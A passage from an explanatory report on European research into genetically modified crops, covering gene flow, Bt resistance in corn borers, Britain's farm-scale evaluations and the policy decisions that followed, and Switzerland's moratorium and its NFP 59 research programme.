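These results are compatible with two opposing views of gene flow. The first is that it matters only if it causes harm. Crops exchanged genes with their neighbours and wild relatives long before genetic engineering, and the consequences depend on the gene. TRANSBAC's antibiotic-resistance genes were already common in soil, and the researchers saw no change in the bacterial community that they could attribute to the plants. They expected that a rarer gene, for breaking down the pesticide lindane, could make a real difference. People who hold this view would object to glyphosate tolerance in weed beet but not to a harmless gene in a neighbour's maize. The 0.9% threshold is a labelling rule, not a safety limit, since regulators have to assess a crop before farmers may grow it.

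The opposing view is that the gene's presence already harms farmers and customers who chose to avoid GM crops. Farmers can lose the higher price that some buyers pay for non-GM maize. SIGMEA's economists warned that buyers who want no GM content might refuse deliveries from an entire region with flexible rules. A farmer there could lose sales even if the harvest met the legal threshold. The project's legal analysis also raised the question of why people who want no part in a technology should pay for its consequences.

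The economists pointed out that coexistence is a problem only if there is a substantial preference for non-GM crops. But a farmer who cannot sell a harvest loses money whatever the buyer's reasons. More pollen measurements cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as harm.

They also need different limits. Labelling depends on the amount of GM material, which farmers can often keep below 0.9%. In a wild population, a few successful hybrids could establish an inserted gene if it helps the plant survive, so complying with the labelling rule is no evidence that wild plants are safe. SIGMEA's researchers concluded that farmers cannot achieve zero GM presence, so if any presence is harmful, no separation distance is enough. Even a national ban might fail near a border. The researchers found that GM maize in France could pollinate fields in Switzerland, despite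 the Swiss moratorium.

### Insects that evolve resistance

A few insects in a large population may carry a gene that helps them survive the Bt toxin. If every field contains Bt maize, those insects leave most of the descendants, and the maize gradually stops controlling the pest. To slow this down, farmers plant refuges of ordinary maize near Bt maize that produces a high dose of toxin. The dose is meant to be high enough that an insect survives only if it has two copies of the resistance gene. The rare survivors mate with the many ordinary insects from the refuge, and their offspring, with only one copy, die on Bt maize.

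The method depends on resistance genes being rare at the start. If one copy of a gene in 1,000 confers resistance and insects mate at random, only one insect in a million has two resistant copies. PROBENBT's researchers tested whether resistance genes were rare in two moths whose caterpillars bore into maize. They inbred family lines from wild moths, which brings together two copies of a rare gene that would otherwise stay hidden, and put the descendants on Bt maize. They found no major resistance genes in 1,345 lines of the European corn borer or 160 lines of the Mediterranean corn borer.

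They concluded from this that probably fewer than one in 1,000 gene copies in European populations carried resistance. The evidence is much stronger for the European corn borer than for the Mediterranean corn borer. A line founded by one mated pair carries four copies of each gene, so the researchers tested about 5,380 copies from the European species and 640 from the Mediterranean one. They found no resistance genes, so the 3/n rule used for feeding trials gives upper limits of about one in 1,800 for the European species and one in 210 for the Mediterranean one, assuming that the test misses nothing.

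Refuges also work only if moths travel to find mates. Populations across Europe were genetically similar, which suggests that the moths move a lot, but about 20% of female European corn borers mated before flying far. In the laboratory, the researchers bred insects up to 16 times less susceptible to the toxin in 23 generations. No caterpillars collected from fields survived on Bt maize plants, but the laboratory results showed that the species could evolve towards resistance.

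Since then, resistance has become common enough to cause practical problems. According to *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, known cases rose from three in 2005 to 26 by 2020. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* gives the same total, in 11 pest species and seven countries. These are cases of "practical resistance", which *Dominance and fitness costs of insect resistance* defines as more than half of a population being resistant, with visible problems in the field. In 2019 Canada reported the first resistant European corn borers anywhere, 23 years after farmers began growing Bt crops. This is consistent with PROBENBT's findings, which described European moths before Bt maize had spread widely there.

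The 26 failures show that resistance is more than a theoretical concern, but they do not show how often refuges have worked. The US EPA requires a resistance plan for every Bt crop, and most US Bt maize and cotton now produce at least two toxins against the same pest, according to *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins*. PROBENBT's researchers had suggested combining toxins against the Mediterranean corn borer because two of them attach mainly to different places in its gut. Combinations are not a permanent solution, however. Of 17 cases of major resistance reviewed in *Dominance and fitness costs of insect resistance*, including cases without field failures, four involved crops with more than one Bt gene.

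### Landscapes and decades

A trial of three or four seasons could not have revealed resistance that took 23 years to appear. Small plots can also hide a decline in insect numbers that the same crop would cause if planted across a whole region, because insects can keep arriving from the surrounding fields. SIGMEA's researchers thought farmers could manage cross-pollination in oilseed rape for the first few years of commercial growing, but didn't know whether farmers could control volunteers (plants that grow from seed left by earlier crops) in the long run.

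More years of observation may not be enough without good records from the start. Prickly lettuce, the wild relative of cultivated lettuce, spread across much of Europe during the twentieth century. ANGEL's researchers used plant collections and historical surveys to link the spread to the warming climate, but they could not tell how much human disturbance of the land, or genes from cultivated lettuce, had contributed. PROBENBT's researchers prepared for a similar problem by freezing corn borers at −130°C, so that later scientists could compare resistant insects with those from before Bt maize was widespread in Europe.

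## The British farm-scale evaluations, 2000–2003

A herbicide-tolerant crop can affect wildlife even if the plant itself is harmless, because it changes what farmers spray and when. The British government tested this in the farm-scale evaluations. Farmers sowed GM beet, maize and oilseed rape next to conventional varieties in more than 250 fields, and researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects on both sides. Based on the results, the government opposed the GM beet and rape in March 2004 and approved the maize with conditions. The maize's developer abandoned it three weeks later.

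### The bargain behind the trials

British farmland had been losing wild plants and animals for decades. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, an ecologist who worked on the trials, attributes this to farmers' switch from spring-sown to autumn-sown cereals in the 1970s and to more effective herbicides. Broad-leaved weeds could still produce seed in break crops, which farmers grow between years of cereals. Insects feed on those weeds, and birds feed on the insects and the seeds. Beet, maize and oilseed rape are break crops, so conservationists feared that spraying them with a broad-spectrum herbicide would leave the weeds nowhere to produce seed.

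English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, raised this concern, and in 1998 the government agreed to run trials. By then several herbicide-tolerant crops had passed most of the regulatory stages (Firbank, Heard and colleagues, 2003, *An introduction to the Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*). The industry agreed to delay commercial planting until the results were available.

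Companies gave up less than this suggests, because the EU halt kept new GM beet and rape off the market anyway. Three types of GM maize had EU consents from 1997 and 1998, but farmers could not grow them either, because no variety was on the British or EU seed list. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, confirmed this to Parliament in February 2004 (Hansard, 2004).

The EU's environment ministers had not named any experiment that would end their halt, but the British government did. The researchers stated in advance the hypothesis they would test, which was that, for each crop, the weed control used with the GM variety would make no difference to farmland wildlife. The hypothesis did not specify how large a loss of weeds or insects would justify refusing a crop, so ministers and their advisers had to decide that.

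Before it knew the results, the government also announced how it would use them to reach a decision. Hansard records that the minister Elliot Morley told Parliament that a journal would first have the papers peer-reviewed. The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the government's statutory adviser on GMOs, would then hold an open meeting and advise ministers.

### Two crops in one field

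The Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, Rothamsted Research and the Scottish Crop Research Institute ran the trials. They started work in April 1999 and spent the first year on the design. The main difficulty was that weed and insect numbers vary enormously between farms and years, which could hide the effect of the crop.

The researchers therefore split each field in two and chose at random which half would get the GM crop. Both halves had much the same soil, weather and surroundings, so a consistent difference between them was probably due to the way farmers managed the crops. The trials covered 60 to 70 fields each of beet, maize, spring oilseed rape and winter oilseed rape. Farmers sowed the spring crops in 2000, 2001 and 2002. The researchers chose farms to represent the range of locations and farming intensity in Britain (Perry, Rothery and colleagues, 2003, *Design, analysis and statistical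 power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*).

Farmers treated the GM half as the manufacturers recommended. On the conventional half they used their normal methods, aiming for cost-effective weed control. This made the comparison realistic, but careless spraying in one half could have distorted it. The steering committee overseeing the trials wanted evidence that farmers had controlled weeds properly in both halves, which the researchers provided by recording herbicide use and tracking how the crops developed.

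Researchers counted seeds in the soil by taking samples before sowing and after harvest and letting the seeds germinate in a greenhouse for 18 weeks. They also caught falling seeds in trays, and ground beetles in pitfall traps 2, 8 and 32 metres from the field edge. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* (Gray, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes these methods and reuses the data.

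Protesters damaged some of the fields. Squire writes that the researchers lost very little data as a result, though some farmers suffered attacks on their property. The researchers analysed the results in secret, and neither the civil servants who paid for the work nor the heads of the three institutes knew the findings before publication.

### How to read a treatment ratio

The researchers reported most results as a treatment ratio, R, which is the count in the GM half of a field divided by the count in the conventional half. An R of 1 means no difference. They combined fields by averaging the logarithms of the counts, so a doubling in one field and a halving in another give an overall R of 1. Averaging the ratios 2 and 0.5 directly would give 1.25, which would wrongly suggest an increase.

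*Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* (Firbank, Rothery and colleagues, 2006) reports an R of 0.70 for the seeds of broad-leaved weeds one year after spring oilseed rape, meaning that the soil on the GM side contained about 30% fewer of these seeds. The top 15 centimetres held 1,419 per square metre on the GM side and 2,045 on the conventional side. The 95% confidence interval for R is 0.56 to 0.86, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

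Perry and colleagues calculated in advance that about 60 fields per crop would give useful results. The published intervals show how sensitive the trials were. For all weed seeds one year after beet, the interval is 0.67 to 0.92, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.081 on a natural log scale. Multiplying by 2.8, as for the feeding trials, gives 0.227, and e^0.227 is 1.25. The beet trial could therefore reliably detect a 1.25-fold difference in weed seeds, or a loss of about 20%. For maize the figure is about 1.34-fold. The trials were less sensitive for some groups, such as grass weeds.

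### Results for the four crops

The results for the three spring crops appeared on 16 October 2003. In beet and spring oilseed rape, the GM halves of the fields had fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies, as Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) reported. In maize, the GM halves had more of all four. Late in the season, the weeds in GM maize weighed 82% more than those in conventional maize and dropped 87% more seed.

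Ground beetles that eat weed seeds were less numerous in GM beet and rape and more numerous in GM maize, in line with the supply of seeds. Springtails, which feed on decaying plants, were more numerous under GM management, perhaps because spraying later in the season left more dead weeds. Most other broad groups of insects and spiders showed no clear difference.

The table shows Firbank and colleagues' R values for all weed seeds in the soil, with 95% confidence intervals. Farmers grew the GM crop for only one season and then sowed non-GM crops on both halves of each field.

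| Crop | Before sowing | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 0.89 (0.76–1.05) | 0.79 (0.67–0.92) | 0.95 (0.81–1.11) |
| Maize | 1.11 (0.97–1.28) | 1.23 (1.00–1.50) | 1.33 (1.06–1.68) |
| Spring oilseed rape | 0.99 (0.77–1.28) | 0.78 (0.66–0.94) | 0.80 (0.67–0.95) |

Spring oilseed rape gives the clearest result. The two halves started equal, and a loss of about a fifth persisted for two years after a single GM crop. The beet and maize figures are less certain because the halves already differed slightly before sowing, presumably by chance. Dividing by the starting ratio makes the first-year effect smaller, with ratios of about 0.89 for beet and 1.11 for maize. This may overcorrect, since part of the starting difference could be sampling error, but the unadjusted figures probably exaggerate the effect. In beet, the difference had also largely disappeared by the second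 year, and the researchers did not know why.

The difference was much larger for some weeds than for weeds overall. A year after the beet crop, the GM side had 63% fewer seeds of redshank, a common broad-leaved weed.

The results for winter oilseed rape followed in 2005. *Effects on weed and invertebrate abundance and diversity of herbicide management* (Bohan, Boffey and colleagues, 2005) found little difference in the total number of weeds, but fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses in the GM halves. The difference in broad-leaved weeds matters for wildlife because those weeds were the original concern. Stackyard (2005), a farming website, reported fewer differences in other insects, slugs and spiders than in the spring crops.

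Firbank and colleagues expected the effects of spring rape and maize on weed seeds to grow with each rotation if farmers kept managing the crops in the same way. The trials had not tested this, since each field had carried a GM crop only once. The researchers measured plants and invertebrates but not birds, so any effect on birds could only be inferred from the loss of food.

### The herbicide as the cause

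Farmers usually spray conventional beet and rape around the time of sowing. This kills the first and largest flush of weeds, but others germinate later, grow beneath the crop and produce seed. With a herbicide-tolerant crop, a farmer can wait and use glyphosate or glufosinate to kill the later weeds too. Any survivors are small and leave little seed.

Maize was different because conventional growers mostly used atrazine, a triazine herbicide. Atrazine stays active in the soil and kills weeds as they emerge. It was so effective that switching to glufosinate left more weeds alive.

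The trials alone could not separate the effects of the GM plant from those of its herbicide, because every GM half had both. But earlier small-plot experiments had found little or no ecological effect from the herbicide-tolerance trait alone. The spring rape and the maize were also both tolerant of glufosinate, yet weeds declined in the rape and increased in the maize. The inserted gene is unlikely to have caused these opposite results, which are easily explained by the different herbicides used on the conventional halves. ACRE expected similar results from conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops.

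The choice of crop also mattered more than the choice between GM and conventional varieties. *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (2003) reports that the numbers of some groups, such as pollinators and predators, differed up to tenfold between beet, maize and rape. The effects of GM management were small in comparison.

### The atrazine problem

The good result for GM maize depended on atrazine, a herbicide that the EU was about to ban. Farmers had used it on the conventional half of about three-quarters of the maize fields. If they replaced it with a milder herbicide, GM maize might lose its advantage.

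Joe Perry, a Rothamsted statistician, and his colleagues reanalysed the data by herbicide in *Nature* in March 2004. They predicted that the ban on atrazine would reduce the relative benefit of GM maize but not eliminate it. *Benefits to biodiversity are 'reduced but not eliminated'* (Connor, 2004) reported that GM maize fields originally had two to three times as many weeds, seeds and invertebrates as conventional ones. The ratio fell to about 1.5 when the conventional maize was grown without atrazine.

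ACRE was less confident that any advantage would remain. Its *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004) stated that conventional fields without triazines had effects on weeds similar to those of GM maize. The two accounts are compatible, because Perry's team did not expect future farmers to manage their fields that way. They expected weeds to be scarcer after the ban than on the triazine-free fields, but far more common than where farmers had used atrazine before the weeds emerged. However, only four of the fields they analysed had received no triazine, so their forecast of a remaining benefit was fairly weak. Neither ACRE nor Perry's team suggested that GM maize would be worse than conventional maize.

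The Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party committee of members of parliament, was more critical. On 5 March 2004 it called the maize comparison "unsatisfactory, indeed invalid", as quoted by Greenpeace (2004). It opposed commercial planting until researchers had retested the maize against less intensive farming.

The trials compared GM maize with what most farmers were doing at the time, and the comparison was sound for that purpose, so "invalid" is too strong. But a licence applies to future seasons, and the committee was right that farmers would soon have to change their methods. A new trial without atrazine would have settled the matter better than a forecast based on four fields.

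### From the results to the decision

ACRE received 68 submissions and held public meetings in London and Edinburgh before it advised ministers on 13 January 2004. SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004) reprints its conclusions. ACRE concluded that managing the GM beet and spring rape as in the trials would harm weeds, and probably also animals that depend on them, such as farmland birds. It found that GM maize would have no adverse effect compared with conventional maize. ACRE based these judgements on the criteria in Directive 2001/18, which replaced Directive 90/220 during the halt, and stressed that they applied only to the herbicide regimes in the trials. English Nature gave similar advice on all three crops.

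Beckett announced the government's decision on 9 March (Hansard 2004). Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and rape anywhere in the EU under the management used in the trials. It would accept the maize, Bayer's Chardon LL, on two conditions. The EU would have to restrict the existing consent so that farmers grew the maize as in the trials, or in another way that did no harm. Bayer would have to monitor changes in herbicide use on conventional maize, and supply new evidence if it wanted to renew the consent in October 2006.

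The government followed ACRE's advice on all three crops, so the research shaped its position. The atrazine dispute had less influence. The audit committee's report appeared only four days before the announcement, and John Whittingdale, speaking for the opposition, claimed that the Cabinet had approved the maize a day before the report came out. Beckett replied that the committee had not been able to take Perry's reanalysis into account. ACRE complained that the committee had not called any of the trial scientists as witnesses.

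On 31 March Bayer gave up its plan to sell Chardon LL in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's complaint that the undefined conditions meant "yet another open-ended period of delay" and would make the five-year-old variety unprofitable. Beckett had expected no planting before spring 2005, so Bayer could have counted on at most two seasons before the consent expired.

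Morley replied that the government had always let the market decide whether GM crops were viable. Brian Johnson of English Nature told Connor that many supermarkets would not buy meat from animals fed on GM maize. Bayer had an interest in blaming the government, but the short sales period and the lack of buyers could each have been enough to deter it. The crop that passed the trials was never sold to British farmers.

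### GM Nation?

In 2003, while the trials were under way, the government sponsored a public debate called GM Nation?, on the recommendation of another of its advisory bodies, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission. The debate ran alongside a review of the science and a study of costs and benefits by the prime minister's strategy unit.

The science review found no verified harm to people or animals from seven years of eating GM crops, and no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. It identified the effect on farmland wildlife as the most important environmental issue. The cost-benefit study concluded that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only limited benefits.

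The public debate was much less favourable. Beckett reported general unease and little support for growing GM crops commercially in the near future. Whittingdale claimed that 90% of the public were opposed and asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored it. Beckett answered that the commission had wanted to find out what concerns and questions people had, and had never intended a referendum.

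The 90% figure cannot represent the whole public, because people at the open meetings chose to attend. If 40% of the public opposed GM crops, and opponents were ten times as likely as everyone else to take part, opponents would make up 4 ÷ 4.6, or 87%, of the participants. Beckett said that people already engaged with the subject were generally much more hostile.

Self-selection does not fully explain the opposition, though. Less engaged people were more open-minded but still very cautious, and their hostility apparently deepened as they learned more. *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize* (Novotny, 2004), which criticises the decision, also cites a MORI poll in which many more people opposed eating GM food than favoured it. The debate therefore probably exaggerated the size of the opposition but correctly showed that few people were eager for GM crops.

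It ended before the results appeared, so it cannot show whether the farm trials changed anyone's mind. Campaigners' first reactions to the results suggest that they did not change theirs. The pro-GM group CropGen announced that GM maize was ready for commercial growing, while Greenpeace claimed that the trials had disproved the alleged benefits of GM seeds.

### Yield, gene flow and time

The researchers did not measure yield, and people on both sides objected. The audit committee thought future trials should measure it. Supporters of GM crops complained in *Nature Biotechnology* that the researchers had answered the wrong questions.

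ACRE defended the omission of yield data by arguing that the two halves of each field contained different varieties, which might yield differently however well the farmer controlled the weeds. Yield would therefore have been a poor check on weed control. This is a good answer to doubts about the wildlife comparison, but a government weighing benefits against harms also needs to know about yield. If a GM crop produces more food per hectare, farmers could in principle leave some land to wildlife.

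Farmers could also spray less. *Management of genetically modified herbicide tolerant sugar beet* (2005) reports that, with different timing, GM beet could leave more weed seeds and more autumn food for birds than conventional beet, without losing yield. Supporters had predicted something like this. Squire doubted that farmers would spray this way voluntarily, since they had adopted winter cereals and stronger herbicides despite the effect on wildlife. But a regulator could have made spraying rules a condition of approval, as the British government tried to do with maize. The trials justified refusing GM beet under the management tested, but not under every possible regime.

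The trials' hypothesis did not cover gene flow. ACRE acknowledged this and assessed gene flow separately, and Squire's institute used some of the trial sites to study it. In mid-2003, Squire and his colleagues warned that oilseed rape sown only two years after a GM trial might contain too many GM volunteers to meet the 0.5% limit that the EU was considering for experimental plants. Meeting that limit required fewer than one volunteer to emerge in every two square metres. The government accepted the advice and asked farmers not to sow rape on former trial fields that year.

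The audit committee also wanted trials of at least four years. ACRE considered this unnecessary because the EU could withdraw a consent if monitoring revealed harm, and argued that releases of GM crops were "not irreversible". That argument is more convincing for maize, which leaves no surviving plants in Britain, than for oilseed rape, which Squire reports can persist for more than ten years on disturbed land and roadsides.

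One season of a GM crop per field was also too short to reveal herbicide-resistant weeds. The opposition feared that such weeds would lead farmers to spray more, as critics said had happened in North America. ACRE pointed out that American soybean growers used the same weight of herbicide per hectare in 2002, when 75% of the crop was herbicide-tolerant, as in 1996, when 7.4% was. It added that weight alone is a poor guide to environmental harm. Neither the trials nor these figures could show what would happen to British weeds over decades.

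### A test for GM crops only

Supporters of GM crops reasonably complained that other changes in farming face no such test. No experiment on this scale preceded the switch to autumn-sown cereals, which affected far more land than the GM crops in the trials. A conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crop would probably affect weeds in the same way but would not need approval as a GMO. Farmers are also free to replace one conventional crop with another, even if that changes insect numbers more than switching to a GM variety would.

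The trials supplied evidence for this complaint. Beckett told Parliament that the best and the worst crops for wildlife were both conventional. ACRE suggested that all major changes in agricultural practice might need scrutiny, according to FarmingUK's *Soil Association responds to ACRE report*.

But unequal treatment does not make the findings wrong. It could be a reason to test other farming changes as well. Conservationists had watched farmland wildlife decline, and they had little reason to ignore a further loss just because nobody had measured the earlier ones. Cost limits how many other changes governments could test this way. The trials cost £5.5 million for four crops, according to IATP. ACRE thought future studies could be smaller, because the results had been consistent across years and places. Perry and colleagues also wanted cheaper designs, but warned against saving money by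 using too few fields.

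## Switzerland's moratorium and its National Research Programme 59

On 27 November 2005, voters in Switzerland, which is not in the EU, approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops commercially. Five days later the Federal Council, the Swiss government, commissioned a research programme on the crops' benefits and risks, and parliament later extended the ban so that the researchers could finish. The Swiss ban was much closer to a pause justified by the need for research than the EU's halt was.

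In August 2012 the researchers reported finding no environmental risk specific to GM crops, but also little benefit for Swiss farmers. Parliament has since extended the ban four more times, and it now runs until the end of 2030.

### A ban with an expiry date

The 2005 vote was on a popular initiative, a constitutional amendment that citizens can put to a national vote by collecting 100,000 signatures. The initiative won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton. According to the Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the amendment prohibited farmers from growing GM plants, and from using GM animals to produce food, until 27 November 2010. Scientists could still sow GM seed for research, under strict controls.

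The Swiss ban therefore had a legal basis and an end date, both of which the EU's halt lacked. It also had a scientific purpose, since one argument for it before the vote was that it would allow time to develop knowledge that Switzerland did not yet have.

The Swiss National Science Foundation, which distributes public research money, ran National Research Programme 59 (NFP 59 in German). The foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants* (2006) sets out the programme's aims. Many voters on both sides had stressed the need for more knowledge, and the planners hoped to help parliament and the public decide in 2009 or 2010 whether to end, extend or modify the ban.

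The timetable made this difficult. Inviting and selecting proposals would take until spring 2007. Government approval for field experiments could take another year, so the planners expected the first experiments in spring 2008. The programme would end in spring 2011, several months after the ban expired. The planners promised an interim report for autumn 2009 but said it could cover at most two seasons of field experiments. They also warned that a programme with so little time and money "cannot provide definitive answers" about the benefits and risks of particular crops.

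The plan contained no exit condition, meaning a finding stated in advance that would end or extend the ban. Its three goals were to identify uses of GM plants that would serve Swiss farming and environmental policy, to assess the existing laws and approval procedures, and to develop standards for risk research and monitoring. Dieter Imboden, president of the foundation's research council, was sceptical about the whole idea. He thought such programmes led people to expect that science would decide a polarised question, which he believed it could not do (Hänggi 2012, *Die Wissenschaft hat gesprochen*).

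In May 2008, two months after researchers had sown the first wheat and before there was any evidence to consider, the Federal Council decided to propose extending the moratorium. On 1 July 2009 it formally asked parliament to extend it until 27 November 2013, mainly so that NFP 59 could finish. It also argued that neither farmers nor consumers urgently needed GM crops, and that Switzerland still lacked rules for keeping them apart from other crops. All the cantons supported the extension, as did farmers', consumers' and environmental organisations. Research circles opposed it, although its stated purpose was to give researchers time. Parliament approved the extension in 2010.

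### Thirty projects and 15 million francs

The Federal Council originally granted the programme 12 million francs. After vandals attacked a field trial in June 2008, the programme received another 3 million to protect its experiments, according to NFP 59's final synthesis, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2012). Some sources therefore give the programme's budget as 12 million francs and others as 15 million. The table shows how the organisers divided the money.

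| Purpose | Projects | Million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biotechnology and the environment | 19 | 6.7 |
| Political, social and economic questions | 9 | 2.2 |
| Risk assessment and decision-making | 2 | 0.6 |
| Reviews of existing literature | – | 0.2 |
| Protection of field trials (added in 2008) | – | 3.0 |

These sums total 12.7 million. The remaining 2.3 million presumably paid for administration and public communication, for which the planners had set aside 1.5 million.

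Research began in the second half of 2007, and the last projects finished at the end of 2011. Eleven of the 30 projects, with a combined budget of 3.2 million francs, examined possible harm to the environment. That share is larger than in the European Commission's 2010 review, where 13 of the 50 projects mainly tested for harm. But the programme's extra budget for guarding its fields was almost as large as its budget for studying environmental risks.

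### The wheat trials

Nine of the eleven environmental projects studied the same GM wheat in the field. Swiss scientists had developed it with public money before the programme began, as a research model and not for sale. According to NFP 59's 2013 brochure *Grüne Gentechnik in der Schweiz*, some of the plants each carried one of six variants of *Pm3*, a gene that protects wheat against the fungal disease mildew. The scientists had isolated the gene from resistant conventional wheat varieties and added a genetic switch to strengthen its effect.

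Researchers sowed the first wheat at Reckenholz, near Zurich, in March 2008. Objections from residents delayed the second site, at Pully near Lausanne, by a year. On 13 June 2008 masked intruders cut down the wheat at Reckenholz with sickles, destroying a large part of the experiments. Vandals attacked the Pully site in each of the next two years. The organisers then installed double fences, cameras, motion detectors and a faster alarm system.

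For every franc spent on research in the field trials, another 1.26 francs went on protection against vandals, the permit procedure and biological safety, so research accounted for only 44% of the total. The law would have required the permits and safety measures even without vandalism. The extra money for protection made up a fifth of the whole programme's enlarged budget. NFP 59 concluded that research projects could not cover such costs themselves and proposed a permanent guarded site for field trials. Parliament agreed, and the site was due to open in 2014.

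The researchers counted helpful fungi and bacteria on the wheat's roots, tested the soil's fertility and studied aphids and other insects. They found no harmful effect of the GM wheat on the environment. Numbers of soil microbes, for example, differed much more between sites and between kinds of cereal than between GM and ordinary wheat.

The wheat resisted mildew in the field, as it had in the greenhouse. But half of the plants examined had problems that had not appeared indoors. They grew less well, their leaves turned yellow and they produced fewer grains. Their flowers also stayed open longer, which let in more ergot, a fungus that makes grain poisonous.

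Scientists within the programme disagreed about whether this risk was specific to genetic engineering. Dirk Dobbelaere, the cell biologist who chaired its steering committee, told Hänggi that it was not, because farmers had known about ergot for hundreds of years. Simon Zeller, who had studied the plants, said that it was. He explained that the resistance gene had worked much more strongly than expected and made the male parts of the flowers less fertile. The female parts therefore had to stay open longer to receive pollen, which exposed them to the fungus. Zeller knew of no case of this happening in nature.

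Dobbelaere was right that ergot is an old problem and that conventional breeding also produces bad plants, which breeders discard after field tests. But Zeller had traced this fault to the way the inserted gene behaved. The fault had not shown up in greenhouse tests, only in a field trial. This is a good argument for field testing plants before approval, whichever method produced them. It is also an argument against vandalising field trials, because opponents of GM crops would have lost one of their best pieces of evidence if the vandals had destroyed everything.

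### What the researchers reported in 2012

Dobbelaere presented the results on 28 August 2012. None of the eleven environmental projects had found a risk that came from genetic modification as such. A review of more than 1,000 studies from around the world supported this conclusion, though it identified four kinds of harm: pests that evolve resistance, damage to non-target organisms, loss of biodiversity, and troublesome weeds after overuse of herbicides. NFP 59 did not count these as typical consequences of genetic engineering, because conventional crops and bad farming can cause them too.

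This definition made the main conclusion easier to reach. If a harm counts as specific to GM crops only when no conventional crop could cause it, few harms will qualify. Even the loss of weeds in the British farm-scale evaluations would not count, because the herbicide caused it. A definition based on the method of breeding is useful for deciding whether GM crops need their own law. But a Swiss voter who wants to know whether growing a certain crop would leave fewer insects in the countryside needs to compare that crop with whatever farmers would otherwise grow.

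The programme included no health experiments. Its organisers saw no reason why people or animals in Switzerland should react differently from those elsewhere, and said the programme was too short for long-term studies. They instead commissioned a review of over 100 scientific articles, which found no harm from GM crops on the market. NFP 59 still recommended setting up an office to collect reports of suspected side effects, modelled on the Swiss system for medicines.

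The economic results were less favourable to GM crops. Because nobody had grown them commercially in Switzerland, researchers at Agroscope, the federal farm research institute, used models to compare five of them with conventional varieties:

| GM crop | Result for the farmer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet | Gain, the largest of the five | Much higher yield and lower production costs |
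| Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape | Gain | Higher yield and much lower production costs |
| Herbicide-tolerant maize | Gain | Higher yield and simpler crop protection |
| Insect-resistant maize | Loss | Savings too small to cover seed and separation costs |
| Fungus-resistant wheat | Loss | Slightly higher yield, but high seed and separation costs |

The gains were small compared with farm incomes, and they depended partly on sowing without ploughing, which is easier with herbicide-tolerant crops. Swiss farmers receive direct payments from the state if they meet environmental conditions, and no GM crop would have earned them more than these payments. If growing GM crops made them ineligible, no farmer would do it, even after the ban ended. NFP 59 therefore recommended that farmers who grew GM crops remain eligible.

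The researchers considered coexistence feasible despite Switzerland's small, scattered fields. Swiss farmers already keep sweetcorn apart from maize for animal feed. Separation would add little to total production costs, but in unfavourable conditions it could still make a GM crop unprofitable. Farmers could reduce the cost by forming zones in which everyone grew GM crops, as in parts of Portugal, where farms are about the same size as in Switzerland.

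People surveyed were split roughly evenly among supporters, opponents and the undecided, and more than 80% wanted to be able to choose between GM and conventional products. swissinfo.ch's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants* puts the share willing to buy GM food at only a quarter. NFP 59's interim report to the government, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2009), had already described Swiss views of GM crops as mostly negative.

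Researchers also sold bread made from GM, conventional and organic maize at market stalls, and about 20% of customers bought the GM bread. That share rose as the price of the GM bread fell. This is better evidence of demand than a survey, because the customers were spending their own money. It suggests that GM food would have found some buyers in Switzerland, though far from a majority.

### Critics inside and outside the programme

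Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had worked on NFP 59. Lucius Tamm of FiBL, an organic farming research institute, said at the press conference that the calculations had left out several costs of growing GM and conventional crops side by side, and that GM crops would need a "considerable" benefit to be worthwhile once these were included. Bernard Nicod of the Swiss Farmers' Association told swissinfo.ch that the programme had not considered the costs of separation at all. The models did include separation costs, but Tamm could still be right that they left some out.

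Urs Niggli, FiBL's director, had sat on a group that advised on the final report. He told Hänggi that there had been a huge desire to present genetic engineering as useful, and that the environmental literature review had systematically dismissed unwelcome results as irrelevant. He also qualified his own institute's reassuring findings on GM maize and soil, because industry had refused to supply seed of the newest varieties, which might have carried greater risks. He concluded that GM crops were probably neither as bad as their opponents claimed nor as useful as their promoters claimed.

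The independence of the environmental review was also questioned. Jeremy Sweet and Detlef Bartsch, who wrote it, both worked with EFSA and belonged to a scientific society that Hänggi describes as a lobby group. He adds that Sweet had links with several biotechnology companies. Dobbelaere replied that the programme had applied strict scientific criteria.

The programme's structure gave critics another reason for doubt. A list published by the Swiss National Science Foundation names two authors for each of the three literature reviews, and all six were current or former members of the steering committee. The same small group therefore chose the projects, reviewed the outside evidence and wrote the recommendations. The reviews could still be correct, and much of their evidence came from researchers with no connection to the programme. But reviewing more than 1,000 studies requires many judgements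 about which results matter, and outside authors would have made those judgements more credible.

Opponents of GM crops objected mostly to the lack of health research. Josianne Walpen of the consumer organisation SKS said there were no independent long-term studies of the risks to people. Marianne Künzle of Greenpeace told the newspaper LZ (2012) that there were hardly any independent health studies, and that it was negligent to speak of low risks in general. The programme's organisers had a good reason not to repeat foreign feeding trials in Switzerland. But a review of existing studies cannot supply long-term evidence if nobody has collected it, and NFP 59 went too far in claiming that its review refuted fears that GM crops might endanger health.

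The EU's GRACE and G-TwYST feeding trials later produced some reassuring long-term evidence from rats. This was the most relevant new evidence on the critics' main complaint, but it could not satisfy everyone who had asked for human data, and it did not end the Swiss ban.

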